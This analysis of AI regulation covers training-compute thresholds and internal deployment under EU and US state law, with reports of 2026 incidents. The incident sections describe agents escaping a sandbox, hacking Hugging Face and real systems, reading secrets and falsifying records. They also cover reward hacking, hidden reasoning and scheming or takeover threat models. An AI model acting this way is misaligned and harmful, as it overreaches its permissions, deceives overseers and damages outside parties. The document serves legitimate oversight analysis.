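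The United States had a federal reporting rule for training until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The rule, part of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about large training runs, including planned ones, and about how they protected the resulting weights. Companies did not need approval for the runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two triggers for reporting. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that the three states later adopted. The second was a data centre with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which would have shown officials who was able to carry out such a run.

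### Protecting the weights

A partly trained model is already worth stealing. By 31 May, the example model's weights are the product of three months of training on thousands of chips. Post-training has not yet added safeguards, so a thief would not have to remove any.

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that under the Code this protection must last for the model's entire lifecycle and must prevent unauthorised release, access and theft. Signatories set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. According to METR, these must include at least outside attackers who don't work for a government, and insiders. The Code counts the model as a possible insider, in case it copies its own weights to an outside computer. Companies may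 apply stricter measures as development progresses.

The Code's minimum security goal does not cover theft by government hackers, who have the most resources and perhaps the strongest motive to steal a frontier model. A company can set a higher goal, but the Code does not require it.

The state laws leave more to the developer. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it prevents anyone from modifying or transferring its weights without permission, and that description is binding, like the rest of the framework. New York's law is similar. In Illinois, the framework duty starts only in January 2028, after the example model's training has ended. None of the three states sets a minimum level of security, so a vague promise carries less legal risk for a company than a precise one.

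The difference is clearest if someone steals the example model's weights on 31 May. The AI Office considers a serious breach of this kind a reportable incident even if nobody has used the stolen weights, and the Code gives signatories five days to report it. Under SB 53, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces it, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt or killed. Even then, it could argue that the stolen weights did not yet belong to a frontier model, because training had used only 8×10^25 operations by 31 May.

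### How post-training counts towards the thresholds

Post-training accounts for 3×10^25 of the example model's operations, or 27% of the total. Both the European and the American thresholds include it. The Commission's rule is broader than the states' and covers all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. It has published examples:

| Counts towards the European total | Does not need to count |
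|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the weights | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to break its safeguards |
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model whose outputs this one learns from |
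| | Training a separate model to score this one's answers |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

Under the rule on discarded data, a developer that generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100. It should probably also count the computing for the many failed attempts in reinforcement learning, although the guidelines don't discuss this case directly.

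The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. For the example model, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.7×10^25 to 1.4×10^26. That range is far above the European threshold, but it includes the American threshold of 10^26. SB 53's definitions don't specify a method or margin of error. A developer that expected to finish close to 10^26 could choose reasonable assumptions that kept its estimate just below that threshold, and California would struggle to prove it wrong.

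### When someone else does the post-training

Many companies further train a model that another company has trained. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes responsible for the resulting model. The Commission says the company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, a change counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

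For the finished example model, a third of the total compute is about 3.7×10^25 operations, more than the developer uses for post-training. If another company took over the model on 31 May, when pretraining ends, a third would be 2.7×10^25, and the company would exceed that by carrying out the same post-training. It would then have to notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties, but its documentation and training-data summary would need to cover only its own changes.

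Companies often don't know how much computing went into someone else's model. If they can't estimate it, and the model poses systemic risk, they instead use a third of the 10^25 threshold, which is 3.3×10^24 operations. For the example model, this is about one eleventh of the usual figure. For ordinary general-purpose models, they use a third of the 10^23 level at which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's review of this summer's changes, still gives 10^23 as the indicative figure.

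The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same change requires more computing power on a larger model. It admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Under the rule, small businesses that adapt a model to, say, legal or medical work also don't have to comply as if they had built it.

A threshold of one third of the original training compute seems much too high as a measure of danger. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, fine-tuning defeated safeguards that relied on post-training alone, using less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. Someone who did the same to a released frontier model would be far below the threshold. The AI Office could still argue that the change in risk was significant, because the threshold is only indicative and, according to Technology's Legal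 Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the assessment is case by case. But a company that used so little compute would have good grounds to think that the rule did not apply to it.

The state laws have no similar rule. Whether they apply depends on the developer's own computing, so probably none of the three covers a company that slightly modifies someone else's frontier model.

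### What the thresholds don't measure

Two models can use the same amount of computing in post-training and turn out very differently. In reinforcement learning, the developer decides what earns a high score. If a coding model scores well whenever its program passes a set of tests, training may reinforce rewriting the tests as well as fixing the program. Training would take about the same number of operations whether the developer noticed this and changed the scoring or missed it.

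The developer also chooses what behaviour to train towards, such as stopping to ask before deleting a file or working for hours without interruption. None of the training rules described here prohibits a particular choice or requires a particular scoring method. The AI Act requires the developer to explain, in confidential technical documentation, the key design choices in training and what the model is designed to optimise for. The Code goes somewhat further by requiring signatories to deal with any unacceptable risk that results from the behaviour they have trained, though it lets them choose how.

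Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Post-training is one possible cause. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if a developer penalises suspicious statements in that reasoning, the model may learn to omit them without behaving any better. So far the Commission has only asked questions, and it has not told either company how to train its models.

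Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's outputs, raises a different problem. The smaller model can acquire much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The European total includes the computing used to generate those outputs, if they are private, but not the computing used to train the large model.

Suppose another company has permission to distil the example model. It uses the model to generate a trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 operations if the model has 500 billion parameters. It then trains a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes another 3×10^24. The total of 4×10^24 is less than half the European threshold and 4% of the American one. The outcome might be different in Europe if the original developer did the distilling, because the Commission treats a provider's later work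 on a model as part of the same lifecycle and mentions distillation when it explains why. The guidelines don't specify where that lifecycle ends and a new model begins.

The thresholds also exclude the computing used to run a model after training. A reasoning model can spend seconds or hours on a problem, and often does better with more time. A company can also run many copies together. Using more time or more copies doesn't change the weights or add to the training total, even if the system can then do things it could not do when it passed its last safety test.

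### Are the thresholds still useful?

Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that laws based on the scale of training are losing their connection to what makes AI powerful. For several years, developers could predict roughly how much a model would improve if they pretrained it with more data and computing power. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs. Regulators could therefore use a computing threshold to identify the most capable models and their developers before the models existed.

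When Caputo was writing in January 2025, several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs. One explanation was a shortage of good text. Caputo cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens worldwide, while leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion, and notes that experts disagreed about whether the limit was close. Meanwhile, reasoning systems were improving in other ways. If that continued, Caputo expected more companies to reach the frontier by more varied methods, and regulators could no longer watch just a handful of them.

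The European total addresses part of this criticism because it includes reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are among the main alternatives to pretraining. The European threshold is only a presumption. The underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the Commission could designate a distilled model with equivalent capabilities or impact. It can also change the threshold without new legislation.

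These answers are weaker than they look, because the AI Office has to know about a small model before it can classify it, and developers of models below the threshold have no duty to notify it. The American laws don't allow even this kind of classification, since they exclude any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever it can do. The answers also don't address computing at the time of use, which Caputo thinks the European wording could cover only if regulators stretched it quite far.

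Most of the pressure in Europe to change the threshold has come from the opposite complaint, that it includes too many models. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their note on artificialintelligenceact.eu. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts also support a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Companies were evidently still spending more on training, despite any limits to pretraining alone.

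The Commission's research centre published six reports in October 2025, and MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists training thresholds among their subjects. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) includes a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. In April the Commission had not committed to an update, and the threshold remains 10^25.

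A higher compute threshold would let the AI Office's small staff concentrate on the most advanced models. But it would not address distillation or longer reasoning, and more of the models that result from them would fall below the threshold. The best argument for keeping some threshold is that no other measure is available so early. On 1 March the example model has no capabilities to test, but its developer already knows, to within 30%, how much computing it will use. That estimate is a good enough reason to notify a regulator, but a model below the threshold should not be assumed safe.

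### Which dates matter for the example model

Suppose the developer settles its computing budget and finalizes its data on 1 February 2027. It then knows that the model will exceed 10^25 operations, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February. If it instead counted two weeks from the day the model passed the threshold, about 12 March, its notice would be more than a month late.

The other duties depend on a mixture of plans and totals:

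| Duty | What triggers it | Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the European Commission | Knowing that the model will pass 10^25 | By 15 February | 2 |
| File New York's disclosure statement | Developing or operating a frontier model in the state | By 1 March if training takes place there | 3 |
| Follow a published framework, including on weight security (California, New York) | Being a large frontier developer | By 1 March, even for a newcomer | 1 |
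| Assess systemic risk and decide whether to proceed (EU Act and Code) | Passing 10^25 | About 12 March, with preparation earlier | 3 |
| File Illinois's disclosure statement | Operating a frontier model in the state | By 1 July if staff there use it | 3 |
| Report critical incidents involving this model's weights (California) | Passing 10^26, on a literal reading | From about 20 June | 2 |
| South Korea's lifecycle duty, if it applied | Reaching 10^26 | About 20 June | 2 |

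If the developer cancelled the run after ten days, it would have used 8.7×10^24 operations. The model would not have been presumed to pose a systemic risk, because its training total would never have passed 10^25. But the developer would still have owed the Commission a notice in February, and the run would still have made a newcomer a frontier developer in California, because both depend on how much compute the developer intended to use.

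A developer might instead increase its planned compute during training. Suppose it had budgeted for 9×10^25 operations in total and decided on 10 June to extend post-training until the model reached 1.1×10^26. It would have notified the Commission in February anyway. But if this was its first frontier model, it would not have been a frontier developer in California until 10 June. It would then need a framework immediately, with more than 80% of the training already done.

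## What happens during internal deployment, and what has gone wrong there?

Staff at the example developer start using the model on 1 July 2027, and the developer releases it on 15 September. For those 76 days, the developer decides what the model can access and who monitors it. If something goes wrong, outsiders usually find out only if the developer tells them or the model damages something of theirs, both of which happened in 2026.

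### How internal use differs from outside use

Companies train the models they sell to refuse some requests, and they also filter conversations and limit which tools the models can use. Staff may work with versions that lack some of these safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Researchers use these models for experiments, but companies don't offer them to the public.

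An internal model may also have access to the company's code, computing clusters and the weights of other models. If it can add code to the company's systems without approval, it can change the software that trains or monitors its successor. Engineers normally review code before it is added, but Stix and colleagues expect AI to write code faster than people can check it. Some of the model's users may be AI systems.

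The most distinctive internal use of a model is building the next one. A developer can use its current model to prepare training data, write training software and run experiments, so a fault in one model could affect later ones.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that much of this was speculative because companies published very little about internal use. There is more evidence now. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company ran internal tests without many of the protections it gives customers.

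### How much AI companies use their own models

Models often spend weeks or months inside a company before release, and some are never released. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its restricted release in April 2026. The example model's 11 weeks are therefore realistic.

In 2024, Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year (quoted by Stix and colleagues). Google DeepMind expected AI to take on increasingly complex research and eventually to do most of the intellectual work on AI safety.

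### Two ways internal deployment could end badly

Stix and colleagues describe two threats. In the first, a company uses AI to automate its research and loses control of the result. Each model helps build a better one, which replaces it and speeds up the work again. Supervisors have less and less time to test each model before the next one arrives.

To show how fast progress could become, they start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so the same result needs a third of the computing. If automated research raised that to nine times, a company would make a year's progress in six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling, since tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold gain each year and a year's progress in four months.

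This acceleration requires AI that can do most of a researcher's job, a company willing to install each new model quickly, and enough computing power to keep experiments from stalling. A worse version adds scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In a hypothetical example from Stix and colleagues, a model is told to improve AI research. Reviews and supervisors slow it down, and training rewards it for getting around them. This can lead to a loss of control only if the developer also fails to notice while the model gains more access.

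The second threat is that a few people use internal models to gain enormous power, in the extreme case by staging a coup. This could happen even if the models were perfectly obedient. The models would have to outperform the best human experts at things like political persuasion and cyber operations, and the people controlling them would have to evade every check inside the company. Stix and colleagues also assume that progress comes mainly from better software, since large chip purchases would alert outsiders.

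The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can run complicated technical projects together, and that a developer can go weeks without noticing what its models are doing. They don't show a model with a long-term plan to take power, and none involved executives plotting a coup.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran them as agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own. The agents were not supposed to have contact with each other or the internet.

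About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

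Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found another way to produce the expected answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

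Some agents objected and refused to take part. Others tried to hide what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. This is worrying for any company that relies on such records to supervise its models.

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
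|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left the first message for other agents | Investigators, afterwards |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | Security leaders, who did not know how the agents were communicating |
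| 8 July | Evaluations resumed, and agents set up a new message board | Investigators, afterwards |
| 11 July | The agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | The public |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI's security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI said that its models were responsible | The public |

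OpenAI and the state of California disagree about how the company learned of the attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. On either account, Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were behind it.

OpenAI invited the outside inquiry. The three researchers spent six days at the company and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models for their experiments. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier events in training and the later break-in to its own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

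The model most responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that applied only on release would never have covered it.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state Attorney General's Office alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that its tests were under strict control. The office says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

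The court has not ruled on these allegations. But OpenAI has written that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. The court may find it harder to decide whether that makes the company legally responsible.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both of which apply to businesses generally. The case therefore doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had deployed the model or how much computing it used in training. The Unfair Competition Law's fines are small per violation, so a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than the money.

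Other states are also looking into the break-in. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that others asked it to preserve documents.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to examine more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was left connected to the internet.

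In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The company found that its models were willing to do harm to finish a task and tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate.

A second disclosure followed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and accessing data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic told the agencies and the White House, and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

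Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported earlier, but one was still rather alarming. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a tip about a homicide, in which it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

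Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Cutting off access would be much harder for engineers who use Claude in their daily work.

These companies are probably not unusual. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

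### Is a test a form of internal use?

The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation, and its first warning signs appeared during training. The three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July also happened during tests. Fewer public examples come from working use, in which staff give a model real tasks. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired authentication tokens, a kind of digital key, during an internal pilot, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic's October report covers both evaluations and internal use.

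The distinction matters because some laws, including California's SB 53, refer to a model's "internal use". If that means only using a model for work, it excludes the evaluation that led to the year's most serious known incident, whereas running the model for any purpose inside the company would include that evaluation and arguably some of the training. Suppose the example developer runs cybersecurity tests in the last week of June 2027, before staff get the model on 1 July, and an agent breaks into another company's servers. On the narrow reading, the break-in would have happened before internal use began.

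There is a reasonable case for requiring fewer safeguards during testing than for customer use. Testers may need to switch off a model's refusals to find out the most it can do, so a law that required every customer safeguard during testing would make the results less useful. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason in its first disclosure for leaving out certain safeguards. But testers can still measure an agent's abilities while monitoring it and using a better-sealed test environment.

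Before the incident, OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that went wrong. A rule limited to working use would have covered the activity OpenAI was already monitoring more closely, but not the evaluations.

### Is internal use safer because the users are known?

Internal use can look safer than release, and so seem to need lighter rules. A company knows its employees, can decide which of them get access, and can dismiss anyone who misuses a model. It can also switch the model off, which nobody can do once the weights are on the internet. A release gives millions of people the chance to misuse the model, including anonymous customers who might want help with a weapon or a fraud.

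Developers have also assessed the danger from the models themselves and found it small. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded for Anthropic that its models in the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In October 2026, METR's best guess was that the risk was still low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

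The argument about known users is strong for deliberate misuse but much weaker for the incidents of 2026, because no company blamed a malicious employee in the cases described here. Controlling who can use a model doesn't control what the model itself can reach. OpenAI knew who had started the evaluation, but it had launched tens of thousands of agents, far more than its staff could follow individually. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first warning in late May and the alert that led it to investigate properly.

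Still, the known damage was limited, and OpenAI's findings suggest that a company can make internal use much safer. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

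OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. These rules, which OpenAI set for itself after the attack, are step 1 on the four-step scale.

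## Do American state laws reach internal deployment?

All three state laws cover internal use of a model, and California's has been in force since January 2026. They mainly require large developers to have a policy on internal use and to send the state confidential summaries of the risks. The developer of the example model doesn't need any state's approval before staff start using it on 1 July 2027, and the public will learn very little about the 76 days before its release.

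### SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a model to a third party, so developers don't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company. Other clauses cover internal use whether or not the developer later releases the model, so they could apply to research models like the one most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

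Two of these California clauses concern the safety framework that a large developer must publish and follow. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

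The clause on reviews only requires a company to describe, in a general framework covering all its frontier models, how it approaches reviews before using a model extensively. The company doesn't have to publish anything about a particular model before staff start using it, or show anyone the result of a review. It does have to carry out any review it commits to in its framework, so this is step 1 on the four-step scale. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) summary of the law suggests a stronger requirement, that before a company uses a model extensively, its framework must explain what safeguards are in place and why the company thinks they are adequate.

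Another clause covers step 2, reporting to the state. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. The word "any" weakens the requirement, because the clause doesn't order the developer to make an assessment. A developer whose framework provides for one such assessment a year might have nothing to send for the other three quarters.

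SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A large developer that lies in a summary, or fails to send one, can be fined up to $1 million. But an honest summary can be very short, because the law doesn't specify its length, its contents or the tests behind it.

Few people will read the summaries, because the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the law doesn't require it to review the summaries. Its annual report to the Legislature and the governor, first due by 1 January 2027, must cover incidents but need not cover the summaries.

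Incident reports are the other way California could learn about internal use. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report this within 15 days of discovering it, unless it happened in an evaluation designed to provoke the behaviour.

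This definition could be hard to apply. In July 2026, for example, some of OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test of hacking ability. The exception probably would not cover this, because the test was not designed to provoke deception. It is less clear whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the known damage was limited.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but they don't need a framework and don't have to send summaries.

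### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied most of these clauses, but the final texts differ in ways that affect internal use:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework must cover internal use | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Apparently from 1 January 2027 |
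| Who can change the three-month schedule | The developer | The developer, if the state agrees | The developer, if the state agrees |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the AI law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

New York's summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state Attorney General, who enforces the law. SB 53's equivalent clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees.

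New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the company approaches it. A vague paragraph on internal use would therefore be harder to defend in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two frameworks as identical, but although they cover the same topics, they differ in the detail they require.

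The New York office can also issue rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, but SB 53 lets California's emergency office issue regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. So if the three-month summaries are uninformative, New York could probably require better ones without new legislation.

The Illinois General Assembly delayed the framework and audit requirements until 2028 but gave no separate date for the summaries of risk assessments, so the summaries seem to be due from 2027, when the law takes effect. For a year, Illinois would then require summaries without requiring the framework under which a company would carry out the assessments. Companies will probably send Illinois what they send California. The law's wording on schedules is clumsy, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* takes it to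 mean that the state's emergency management agency must agree to any change.

Both states will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The Illinois law, as enacted, covers developing and deploying a frontier model as well as operating one, so a developer must file a statement before it trains a model in Illinois. Neither the statements nor the lists show which models a company's staff are using.

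### Three gaps in the rules

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Kwon and Casper identified three weaknesses in how American and European rules treat internal use. They wrote before New York amended its law and Illinois enacted one, so their criticisms need checking against the current texts.

The first weakness is unclear scope. California and New York don't define "extensively", and neither does Illinois, which later copied the word. Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long or how heavily staff use a model, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how much they rely on its output. A company that counted only users could decide that a pilot with 20 engineers was not extensive, even if each engineer was running hundreds of agents.

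However, in all three laws this word appears only in the clause on reviews, so less depends on it than Kwon and Casper suggest when they describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. The summaries, and the part of the framework about managing internal risk, cover any "internal use". That term is also undefined, which is a bigger problem, because a company that read it as excluding tests could omit from its summaries the kind of test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

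The second weakness is that companies assess a model at one moment and then keep changing it. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January. Every day in February, staff fine-tune it, connect it to new tools and change how they use it. By March it may be able to do much more, but the company has judged each change too small to matter. Staff may also have made several versions of the model or combined it with others, none of which the January assessment covered.

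The texts support this criticism. Companies must say in their frameworks how they decide that a model has been "substantially modified", but that decision only determines whether they must publish a new transparency report when they release the model, so it has no effect on a model that stays inside the company. The next summary might describe the changes, but it may not be due for up to three months. In the Hugging Face case, only 70 days passed between the first message an agent left for other agents and OpenAI's public statement that its models were responsible. A summary sent at the end of June could easily have omitted the problem, since security leaders still didn't know in early July how the agents were communicating.

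The third weakness is that regulators can't see which models exist. When a company releases a model, customers, journalists and researchers soon find out what it can do, but internal use produces no such evidence. This makes enforcement circular, because a regulator may need information about a model to establish that the law applies, and may have no power to demand that information until it has established this. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

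The lists in New York and Illinois help a little by showing which companies to ask. Illinois will go further in 2028, when an auditor with access to company records will check whether companies meet their duties, including the duty to send summaries. California has neither a list nor an audit. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to manage risk while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. For internal use, the law gives little power to verify, since it doesn't authorise the emergency office to test a model or demand the data behind a summary.

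The California Attorney General can subpoena companies, but has already accused OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs to build more capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### What has California done with the summaries?

By the start of December 2026, a company on the standard schedule would have sent California three summaries. The state does not appear to have disclosed how many it has received, which companies sent them, or whether anyone acted on them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a company's weak points could help an attacker. But the number of summaries received would reveal little that an attacker could use, and without even that number, nobody outside the government can tell whether companies are complying.

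In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing tougher rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). California's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, in consultation with the emergency office that receives the summaries. However, the announcement does not mention the summaries (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

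The recommendations would extend California's rules much further into internal use. The state, rather than each company, would set minimum standards, and independent testers would check companies during training, development and deployment. California would be able to order a company to shut down a dangerous model and to limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. These are proposals, and SB 53 remains unchanged.

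### A common report for internal use

A company that operates in California, New York and the EU has to explain its internal risks to each of them. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose one report that would satisfy all three. Their guide, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is mainly for the teams that evaluate models inside companies, but regulators and auditors could also use it to judge the reports they receive.

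The guide analyses internal use in terms of three risk factors and two threat vectors, or routes to harm. One threat vector is an insider, such as an employee who misuses a model. Harm requires all three risk factors and at least one threat vector, so a company can reduce the danger by removing any one factor. For example, a model that can disable the company's monitoring is less dangerous if it has no access to the monitoring software.

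For each of the six combinations of factor and threat, the guide lists indicators that the company should report. The example developer might report how much of the model's code goes into use without human review, or how many employees can switch off the model's safeguards (these examples are not from the guide). Maheshwari and colleagues would send the indicators on insider threats mainly to regulators in confidence, since publishing them could help a dishonest employee. To keep the work manageable, the report can usually focus on the company's most capable or riskiest internal model.

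The most useful part of the proposal is its timing. Whenever a company began internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model, it would have to write a report arguing that this use was safe. The example developer would therefore write one for 1 July instead of waiting for the end of the quarter. This would partly fix outdated assessments, though the company would still judge what counted as substantial. It would do less about verification, because the company would write the report itself.

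The standard is voluntary and more demanding than the state laws. Maheshwari and colleagues say those laws require reports on safeguards and remaining risks, but SB 53 requires only a summary of any assessment the company has made. A regulator could use the guide to ask better questions. New York's office is best placed to do this because it can make rules.

### Which employees can report a danger?

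With so little outside checking, a regulator may learn that a summary is misleading only if an employee reports it. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

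Most engineers who use an internal model are probably not covered employees under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law protects them if they report a violation of SB 53, but they don't have SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. This is a serious omission because companies write most of their own rules on internal use, so an engineer might see a model with far too much access and find that the company's framework permits it.

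Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law still protects covered employees. If they show that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

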